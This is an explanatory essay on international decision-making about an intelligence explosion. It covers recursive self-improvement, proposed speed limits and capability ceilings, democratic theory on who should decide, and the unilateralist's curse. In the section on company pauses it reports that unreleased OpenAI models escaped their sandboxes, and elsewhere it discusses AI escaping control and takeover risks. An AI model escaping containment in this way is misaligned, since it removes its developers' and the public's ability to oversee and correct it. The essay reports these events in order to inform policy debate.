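# How countries could decide together whether to go ahead with an intelligence explosion

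## What an intelligence explosion is and who decides about it today

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research, so that AI, and then technology in general, advances much faster than before. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the term in 1965. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next. An intelligence explosion could lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.

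An intelligence explosion would affect every country. For now, the decision to go ahead lies with the few companies that build frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and with the governments of the United States and China, where most of those companies are based.

### How AI could speed up AI research

An AI company develops better models using compute (the specialised chips and processing that train and run them), data, and its researchers' ideas. It takes a long time to add researchers, but if a model could do a researcher's job, the company could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Some of those copies would work on making models run on less compute. A discovery that halved the compute each copy needs would double the number of copies the same chips could run, and the additional copies could help find further improvements.

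Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how fast discoveries get harder to make. When efficiency doubles and the number of chips stays fixed, the company has twice the research effort it had before. If sustaining the old rate of improvement now takes less than twice the old effort, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If it takes more than twice, progress slows, even with AI doing all the research. Which of these happens is an unsettled empirical question. Extra researchers also do little to speed up some steps, because experiments still need chips and training runs still take time.

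There is a case for a large speed-up even if the loop doesn't accelerate by itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) starts from two trends that already held when it was written. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends mean that the number of AI "researchers" the world could run grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

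At that rate, if AI research effort were 4% of human effort one year, it would equal human effort the next year and reach 25 times human effort the year after. People would then contribute about 4% of the total.

MacAskill and Moorhouse regard 25-fold as a low estimate, since it counts only extra copies and ignores the gain from smarter ones. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run could raise it to 75-fold. But they also expect the trends to weaken. The largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they hit limits such as electricity supply. Combined with a 1,000-fold gain from better algorithms, that would increase effective training compute ten-million-fold over a decade, or about fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold a year up to 2025. Their figures date from March 2025, and some of the effect they predicted has since appeared. METR,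 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### From faster AI to faster technology

A model able to do AI research could do a good deal of other research too. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that such models would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress, at the pace of the last hundred years, in less than a decade. The thousandth researcher on a problem adds less than the first, but a tenfold speed-up from research effort that multiplies 25-fold every year leaves a lot of room for diminishing returns. The speed-up would be greatest in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smallest in particle physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive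 experiments.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a century of technological progress in a decade by replaying the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not speed up along with the technology, so one can equally imagine technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been different and far riskier.

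At that pace, twenty years' worth of technological change would occur while countries spent two years negotiating a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some remedies, including agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives, are feasible only if work on them begins before the explosion.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt the timetable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

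Both camps expect institutions to lag behind the technology. Kapoor and colleagues think this will slow AI's effects, because a new medicine does nothing until hospitals prescribe it and a new production method does nothing until factories adopt it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the lag is dangerous, because governments would fall behind events. Which of them is right probably varies with the effect in question. Most economic gains need the cooperation of thousands of organisations, while a cyberattack, a new weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control needs almost no cooperation. AI research falls somewhere in between. A good deal of it has checkable answers (a new training method lowers the error rate or it doesn't), and a handful of companies can reorganise themselves around it without waiting for the rest of the economy.

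### Whether there would be a launch to vote on

An intelligence explosion may have no clear starting point comparable to the first test of a bomb, though an international decision on whether to go ahead seems to presuppose one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a broad spectrum. At one end are things Anthropic has done for years, such as using models to speed up the arithmetic on its chips or to write code that filters data. At the other end is "full RSI", in which models build their successors, which build theirs, with no human intervention or understanding. He says that AI can't do this yet but may be able to in the near future. AI companies are already some way along the spectrum.

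If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a vote on whether to start an intelligence explosion would miss much of what matters, because the consequences would depend on a long series of choices about how societies use AI. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, there would still be no visible jump in progress, but AI could go from making a minor contribution to a dominant one in about two years, so a government that waited for an unmistakable sign would act late.

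So states that want to decide jointly would have to draw a line somewhere in a gradual process and accept that its position is partly arbitrary. Laws often do this, as with the age of majority. States may have to make several decisions, each about the next stage, and much of the argument will be over where one stage ends.

### Who bears the result, and who makes the choice

An AI model that escaped its developer's control or a pathogen designed with AI's help would not stay within one country's borders. MacAskill and Moorhouse list both dangers, along with what they call human takeover, in which whoever controls superintelligence could use it to overpower everybody else. A country with no frontier AI of its own would have little to resist with. Economic disruption would also reach countries that had no part in building the AI systems that replaced their workers.

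The gains could spread as widely as the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. A country with a heavy burden of disease therefore has reason to want speed as well as caution, and a procedure that counted only the risks would leave out much of what is at stake for its citizens.

Yet very few people make this choice. Parekh's newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) recounts that Amodei published his September essay on a Saturday morning, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all publicly agreed that the pace should slow. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Four executives had set the industry's position in one day on a question that concerns eight billion people. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports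 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees about three paths the industry had discussed, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that AI runs on).

Some people at AI companies say openly that too few people are making these decisions. Sam Altman said in August that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI while nobody else had any say (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*).

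Governments can overrule the companies. In June 2026, by Parekh's account, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. But a government can do this only to companies it has power over, so the choice rests with the US and Chinese governments. Brazil or Kenya could refuse to let a model be sold at home, but couldn't stop a company in California from training it.

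### Pauses the companies imposed on themselves

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) had escaped a training sandbox, and that this pause hurt its competitive position.

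On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay, moving the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times, the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

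These restraints are real and expensive, but the people who adopted them can revoke them, and their companies compete for the same customers. Anthropic also now answers to public shareholders, because it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wants the law to require restraint that is now voluntary. His essay of 30 November outlines a US law with five parts: companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model; government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it; independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee; a speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement; and government would help pace the frontier as a whole. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, government could block its release, or its training and use inside the company. Mowshowitz's part-by-part review, *On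 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), quotes Amodei as wanting federal law mainly to set a minimum standard, with states free to go further and companies still liable for harm caused by lack of care.

The speed limit is a waiting period. A company that trains a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models for some time, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

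Two groups have estimated how long a delay this would cause. Both used a forecasting model that the AI Futures Project built, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays to two milestones on the way to superintelligence. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

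| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays add up over successive models, but they stay small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Lifland estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at two or three days. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. The mathematician Häggström (2026) had likened the September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.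 After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about what it would take to make the risks of AI very small, and this bears on whether other countries need to be involved at all. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China (the time China would need to reach America's present capability) is much shorter than that. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown.

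Whether the United States needs an agreement with China depends largely on how long it takes to learn to build superintelligence safely. If a few extra months are enough, the United States could perhaps delay that long on its own. If it takes longer than the American lead over China, no domestic law can provide enough time, and some agreement becomes unavoidable.

Amodei's September plan included coordination with China on AI safety, alongside continued controls on chip exports. But as Lifland notes, he mentions international coordination only sparingly in the second essay. The law he outlines would be American, so it would not cover a laboratory in Shanghai, and an American agency could lengthen the wait. Earlier in the year Anthropic had floated "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, with few specifics, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start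 improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company loosely modeled the idea on arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their ban on those missiles between the two of them, although the Soviet ones threatened mainly Europe and Asia.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI gets ahead of people, whereas Amodei wants to limit how fast it improves. They propose that frontier companies agree on a ceiling for how capable superintelligence can be relative to humans, and raise it as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They argue that even a perfectly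 aligned system, one that shares its makers' aims, might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond their understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

A ceiling needs a measure, and OpenAI backs perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gave every actual next word a chance of one in ten would score 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute for a single text, but it has problems as a basis for a treaty, or even for a deal between companies. The score depends on which text the model has to predict and on how the model divides it up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the idea,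 concedes that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step before they answer. Faisal notes that OpenAI computed its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

OpenAI has said that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but not where it should be. Constantin points out that the proposal also has no one to check compliance and no penalty for companies that break the rules. Faisal finds no timetable in it and no role for government. The lack of a government role is odd because Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say which society or how it would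 decide.

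## Who has a claim to be consulted

A vote can't settle which society should decide how far AI may surpass people, because someone first has to choose the voters. Miller (2020) points out in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that if a second democratic body chooses them, someone has to choose its members too, and so on without end. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem.

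The main proposals would give a say to everyone the decision affects, to everyone it binds, to every sovereign state, or to each party in proportion to what it stands to lose. We can compare them using four hypothetical states. In a frontier state of 300 million people, the government is about to let its companies hand most AI research over to AI. We will call this the launch, although in practice it would be one stage in a gradual process. A chip-making state of 20 million supplies the processors. A populous state of one billion and an island state of 100,000 have no frontier AI.

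### Everyone affected

Roman law held that "what touches all must be approved by all". Goodin defended a modern version of this all-affected principle in 2007 and restates it in *Democratically Binding* (2011). He argues that everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect should have a vote. The actual decision can't determine who votes, because nobody knows whom it will affect until the voters have made it. And if only the actual agenda counted, a frontier state could leave profit-sharing with poorer countries off it, then claim that those countries had no interest in the matter.

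Goodin accepts the implication that there should be a single worldwide electorate. He thinks including too many people does little harm, since those with nothing at stake would vote at random. In the imaginary case, the populous state would have 76% of the votes, the frontier state 23%, the chip-making state 1.5% and the island less than 0.01%. The islanders could vote but would have almost no chance of changing the result. Miller warns that including a minority can even backfire if the majority hardens its position in response.

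Other critics deny that being affected entitles anyone to a vote. Robert Nozick's counterexample, which *Who Should Decide?* (2024) discusses, is that rejected suitors may be heartbroken but have no say in whom someone marries. Miller adds that job candidates don't sit on the committee that chooses among them. He concludes that people whose interests are at stake can usually demand that the decision-makers give those interests due consideration, which is less than a right to take part.

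Launching an intelligence explosion is not much like a marriage, because someone killed by an AI-designed pathogen loses something she had a right to, and a rejected suitor does not. *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), part of a book edited by Archon Fung and Sean Gray, answers Nozick in a similar way, by limiting the principle to people's essential interests in developing and governing their own lives.

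In *Defining the demos*, Saunders would protect outsiders without giving them a vote, by forbidding a people to impose harms on them. That works for a nuclear power station, which can be built away from the border. But nobody yet knows how to remove the risk from launching an intelligence explosion, so a strict ban would rule it out unless outsiders agreed to bear the risk, which would require consulting them.

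*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* raises a different problem. It argues that Goodin's broad reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but that it can't separate those who should have a say from those who shouldn't. This is a serious defect for most decisions, but less so for an intelligence explosion, where it is plausible that everyone has a claim to be consulted.

### Everyone bound

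Under the all-subjected principle, the people who must obey a decision should have a say in it. Miller finds this more convincing than the all-affected principle, because a government that makes and enforces laws shapes the whole course of people's lives and could dominate them. A say in those laws gives people some protection.

The principle's scope is less clear. States claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting, piracy or terrorism, so on a literal reading nearly everyone is subject to American law and should help make it. Miller replies that a threat most people have never heard of doesn't shape their lives. *Who Should Decide?* points out that the police can rightly keep an intruder out of an apartment without giving the intruder a vote. *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* argues that the principle picks out the wrong people whether "subjected"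 means legally bound or coerced.

The principle gives a perverse result when applied to the launch. The islanders would get no say in a permit for a company in the frontier state, even if the launch could kill them, because the permit doesn't require them to do anything. They would get a say in a treaty barring them from building superintelligence, because it would bind them, even though they have no means of building it. If the frontier state later used superintelligence to rule everybody, the principle would entitle the whole world to a vote, but by then nobody could enforce the claim.

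### The consent of states

In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Song rejects both principles and argues that the group entitled to decide democratically should be the people of a state. Each state's people could then decide at home, and their governments could make agreements on their behalf. International law already largely works this way. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that states are bound only by rules they have accepted.

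Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, defends requiring each state's consent on democratic grounds. She argues that democratic peoples reasonably disagree about what the law should be, and that the requirement gives each of them an equal voice. Her argument covers only democratic states. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, object to the broader view that states' consent confers legitimacy whether or not they are democratic. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, and don't see how governments that are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights could confer that right by signing a treaty.

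A state's right to consent lets it refuse a rule, but doesn't let it stop another state from launching an intelligence explosion. If no treaty limits AI, the frontier state can launch without asking anyone, and it can refuse to sign a treaty that would stop it. The chip-making state could withhold its chips, but that power comes from its factories rather than from any right to consent.

Insisting on everyone's consent can also lead countries to make decisions outside formal international law. *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch 2014) found that international law on competition, climate change and the financing of terrorism stayed largely consensual, but that informal and unilateral arrangements, often markedly hierarchical, increasingly sidelined it. The United States and China might likewise bypass an AI treaty that needed 193 signatures by reaching a private understanding.

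### A say in proportion to the stakes

If democracy is a way of adding up interests, people with more at stake should arguably have more influence, as Tännsjö notes in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*. *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* explains why equal votes still usually work well enough. A parliament decides many matters, and a voter with little at stake in one has more at stake in another, so the differences roughly balance out. They may not balance out in a body with a single purpose, such as a water board or a convention on the intelligence explosion.

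It is hard to measure how much each party stands to lose. Asking them would encourage exaggeration, and the answer also depends on what is counted. Counting lives leads to one vote per person, since everybody has one life to lose. Counting money favours the frontier and chip-making states, while counting the survival of nations gives a small island nation the same claim as a populous one. Someone with an incurable disease could also lose a great deal from delay.

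Unequal votes would also look like a ranking of people's worth. *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* therefore recommends equal votes, with other kinds of influence varying according to need. For example, every citizen votes on education policy, but parents get an extra voice through parent-teacher associations. In an AI convention, the chip-making state could get a special hearing on export limits and the island could get one on compensation for harm, but neither would get extra votes.

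| Principle | Frontier state | Chip-making state | Populous state | Island state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone affected | 23% of votes | 1.5% of votes | 76% of votes | Under 0.01% of votes |
| Everyone bound | Votes on the launch | Votes only on a treaty that binds it | Votes only on a treaty that binds it | Votes only on a treaty that binds it |
| Consent of states | May launch, and may refuse any treaty | May refuse any treaty | May refuse any treaty | May refuse any treaty |
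| Proportional to stakes | Strong claim if money counts | Strong claim if money counts | Strongest claim if lives count | Equal claim if nations count |

Each state could find a defensible principle that favours it, so states seem unlikely to agree on one. *Who Should Decide?* argues that no single principle works as a general rule, because who should have a say depends on the values at stake and on what is feasible. Its Italian author lived in Britain during the Brexit referendum and resented having no vote in it more than having no vote in the 2016 US presidential election, despite thinking the US result mattered more. Letting long-term EU residents vote would have been easy, and Britain was changing the terms on which they had moved there.

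More than one principle can also apply to the same party. If a launch would endanger people, they have a claim to be heard before it happens, and if a treaty would bind states, they have a claim to help write it. The island can make both claims, though neither gives it a veto over the launch.

### The unilateralist's curse

Another reason to consult widely doesn't depend on fairness. Suppose five actors could each start an intelligence explosion. All five want what is best for the world, and each decides alone. The launch would be harmful, but each actor has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is about 41%.

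If each actor holds back with probability 0.9, all five hold back with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one launches is 41%. With 20 equally cautious actors, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In general, if each of N actors has a probability p of mistakenly launching, the chance of a launch is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the problem after the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. In their model, each actor's estimate is the true value of an initiative plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single actor mistakenly goes ahead 16% of the time, but with four actors there is about a 50% chance that at least one does.

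Larger groups usually judge better because individual errors cancel out when averaged. But when any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more that member tends to overestimate the value of acting. Many landowners could have released rabbits in Australia, for example, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who released them in 1859 thinking they would do little harm.

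The 41% shouldn't be read as a forecast. AI companies read much of the same research, so their errors overlap, and if all five always erred together, the chance would be only 10%. Competition raises the chance, because a company that stands to profit will find it easier to believe that a launch is safe. The model also assumes that a launch is equally valuable whoever undertakes it. In AI this is often disputed. An American official, for example, may think an American launch acceptable and a Chinese one disastrous.

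### When anyone can block

The curse also works in reverse. Suppose a step would be beneficial, all five parties must approve it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that somebody blocks it is again 41%, and with 20 parties it is 88%. If all 193 members of the United Nations had a veto, the chance of unanimous approval would be about one in 700 million.

Bostrom and colleagues point to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Members often defend their vetoes by appealing to the common good. The United States, for instance, defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by saying that the resolution would impede peace talks. So a right to be consulted is much safer to grant widely than a right to block.

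### Whom to ask before acting

Actors who can't confer can reduce the curse by discounting their own optimism. In one version of the model, an actor who knows that three others face the same choice should go ahead only if it estimates the value of doing so at more than 1, rather than more than 0. If actors can confer, they can do better by sharing their evidence or deferring to a majority vote. With five voters and the same 10% error rate, a majority would approve a harmful launch less than 1% of the time and block a beneficial one just as rarely.

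Bostrom and colleagues cite a precedent in biology. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research that spliced DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

Bostrom and colleagues note that polling only those capable of acting can skew the result, even though this group is the obvious one to poll and usually easy to identify. Some countries may lack the capability because they judged the project a bad idea and never developed it. Similarly, a poll of frontier AI companies would leave out anyone who had refused to start one because of the danger, so the voters would lean towards optimism.

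The case is harder for a state that intends to launch regardless of the vote. Bostrom and colleagues see an argument for denying it a vote, since it wouldn't make the sacrifice that the others make. Denying it a vote might be fair, but the state could still launch, so the others would have good reason to keep talking to it.

The main objection to deferring to the group is that progress often comes from mavericks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to Bostrom and colleagues, defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider poll, including the public, might have backed Ellsberg.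 The possibility that a wider poll would have backed him is a reason to consult people outside the AI companies. The case for acting alone is also weakest when a mistake would be irreversible and affect everyone.

### Those who cannot attend

Children, future generations and possibly some AI systems have interests in the outcome but can't take part in the decision. Goodin's principle covers everyone whose interests are affected, so it requires some protection for those who can't vote. He suggests guardians for children, and discusses a proposal to give parents extra votes to cast on their children's behalf. He would rather give these votes to grandparents, because he suspects they are more disinterested.

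Guardians must know what the people they represent want and care enough to pursue it. Both conditions are harder to meet for more distant generations. If everyone has two children, a person has 1,024 descendants ten generations on, and each of them has 1,024 ancestors in that person's generation. (Goodin gives 256, the figure for eight generations.) Nobody can feel a parent's responsibility for so many strangers, so Goodin prefers public duties written into law. A Commissioner for the Future could intervene when a government breached those duties, either as an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints) or through reserved seats in parliament. A majority could still overrule the commissioner, but Goodin thinks that would be undemocratic.

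A convention could also reserve some questions for later. Goodin holds that a sovereign people may not bind its successors, because they have the same right to make their own laws. On that reasoning, today's states shouldn't permanently divide up the resources of space or create a world authority that nobody could later remove. Launching an intelligence explosion raises the same issue, because the next generation can still go ahead if this one waits, but may be unable to undo a launch. A commissioner for future people would therefore probably favour caution, while the sick people who need faster medical research are alive now and can speak for themselves.

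Whether an AI system could be sentient, with experiences that matter to it, is unsettled. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a treaty that would include a process of global reflection on the possible emergence of sentient AI. They also want signatories to consider the rights of future generations, but don't specify who would represent sentient AI or future generations.

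In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Arrhenius mentions proxies as a way to represent beings that can't take part. For AI systems, a proxy looks safer than a vote, because a company with enough chips could train a model to support its position and then run a million copies, each with its own vote. But a proxy would have trouble finding out what a model wants, since the people who know most about it are its developers, who have a commercial interest in the answer. Until someone finds a better way to tell, states could at least avoid permanently fixing the legal status of AI systems.

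### Too many voices, and the wrong ones

Consulting eight billion people about every decision would be impossible. *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* offers two alternatives. One is a higher tier of government, with representatives elected by everyone and authority only over matters that cross borders. The other is a set of bodies that each handle a different issue, with people also exerting influence through advocacy groups and public argument. The second is much closer to existing institutions, such as UN agencies and treaty organisations, and citizens' assemblies could add to it.

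Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that countries don't yet depend on each other enough for justice to require them to give up much of their sovereignty to a common legal order. This is a good argument against a world parliament, but a weaker one against an agreement confined to frontier AI, where one country's choice could endanger all the others.

The more troubling objection is that many governments don't answer to their people. If every state had a say, dictators would help decide what free peoples may do, and Buchanan and Keohane's criticism of state consent would apply in full. Admitting only democracies would avoid this but exclude China, one of the two states where a launch is most likely, and an agreement that left China free to go ahead would protect nobody. Excluding undemocratic states would also shut out people who face the same risks as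 everyone else and already have no voice at home.

Democracies can be unaccountable to outsiders too. A Kenyan has no more control over a decision made by American voters than over one made in Beijing. Although Buchanan and Keohane have doubts about state consent, they argue that an institution can deserve support without being fully just, and that withholding support until it is would obstruct progress towards justice. A convention that gave undemocratic governments a hearing, but no power to commit other countries, could meet that lower standard. At present, the alternative is for a few companies and two governments to decide, and one of those governments isn't accountable to voters.

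## What question is put, and what happens if no one agrees

Once states have decided who takes part, they have to agree on the question to vote on, and its wording can determine the result. Suppose that 30 of 100 delegations want AI companies to proceed freely with an intelligence explosion, 40 want them to proceed under a speed limit, and 30 want them to stop. Seventy delegations would say yes if the chair asked whether the intelligence explosion should go ahead, and 70 would also say yes if the chair asked whether states should restrict it. Governments that wanted to proceed and governments that wanted restrictions could then both claim a mandate.

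Poll results also depend on the question. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. People might answer differently if they were asked about postponing a cure for cancer.

### Five options

Proceeding freely would leave the pace to companies and their governments. The usual argument for it is that a country that stopped would fall behind its rivals. After the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is an argument against one country stopping alone, but a convention could ask both to stop. Roussel and colleagues model two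 states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. They find that a joint halt can serve both states' self-interest if each regards losing control of AI as bad enough compared with losing the race. If the states are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than catastrophe, they race. The best argument for proceeding even if rivals would agree to stop is that delay would harm people who are already ill or old.

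A speed limit would let AI research continue but restrict how far AI can drive it. Amodei's waiting period is one version. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026) asks countries to press companies to limit the practice until researchers have made it safe, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged earlier that month. Companies could keep selling their current models and improving them with human researchers, so states would give up less than under a halt. But a mild limit may gain only a few months.

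If states chose to proceed in steps, a developer would have to prove each step safe before taking it, as with OpenAI's proposed ceiling on capability. States could then use the evidence from one step to decide on the next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that such rules might in theory be better than a ban, but that regulators would struggle to define the criteria precisely enough (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026).

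Others want to stop until certain conditions hold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes a draft agreement. They note that many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that societies take strict precautions, for instance in the nuclear industry, against dangers hundreds of times less likely that would kill millions of times fewer people. They concede that a halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry.

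The last option is a prohibition with no end date. Miotti (2026), who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that there is no technical solution in sight for keeping people in control of AI far more capable than they are, and that it is in no country's interest to build such AI or let others build it. He also thinks time is short, because superintelligence may soon take so few chips to build that inspectors could no longer detect the work. He gives no condition for lifting the ban. The practical difference from a conditional halt is that under a conditional halt, developers would know what they had to show.

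### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal for a conditional halt is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in" (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Over 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that signatories ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

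Readers interpreted the sentence differently. Bloomberg described a ban until companies can deploy the technology safely, while one signer, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and "not a call for a temporary pause". Both readings are possible because "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary but leaves open whether meeting them would be enough. A treaty would have to settle that, and some signers would probably then withdraw their support.

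It would also have to define scientific consensus. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys covering more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as a permanent loss of human control. If consensus meant that nine in ten researchers put the chance below 10%, that share would have to fall to 10% or less. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

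The Statement doesn't name anyone to certify the result. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that would profit from a favourable verdict. A panel of scientists nominated by governments might split along national lines. If the panel had to be unanimous, a single member could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely.

The condition may be especially hard to meet while the prohibition lasts. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown. A ban on building the system would prevent that progress. Scher and colleagues see the need to learn from such a system as a reason not to build it, because the hardest problems will probably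 appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure.

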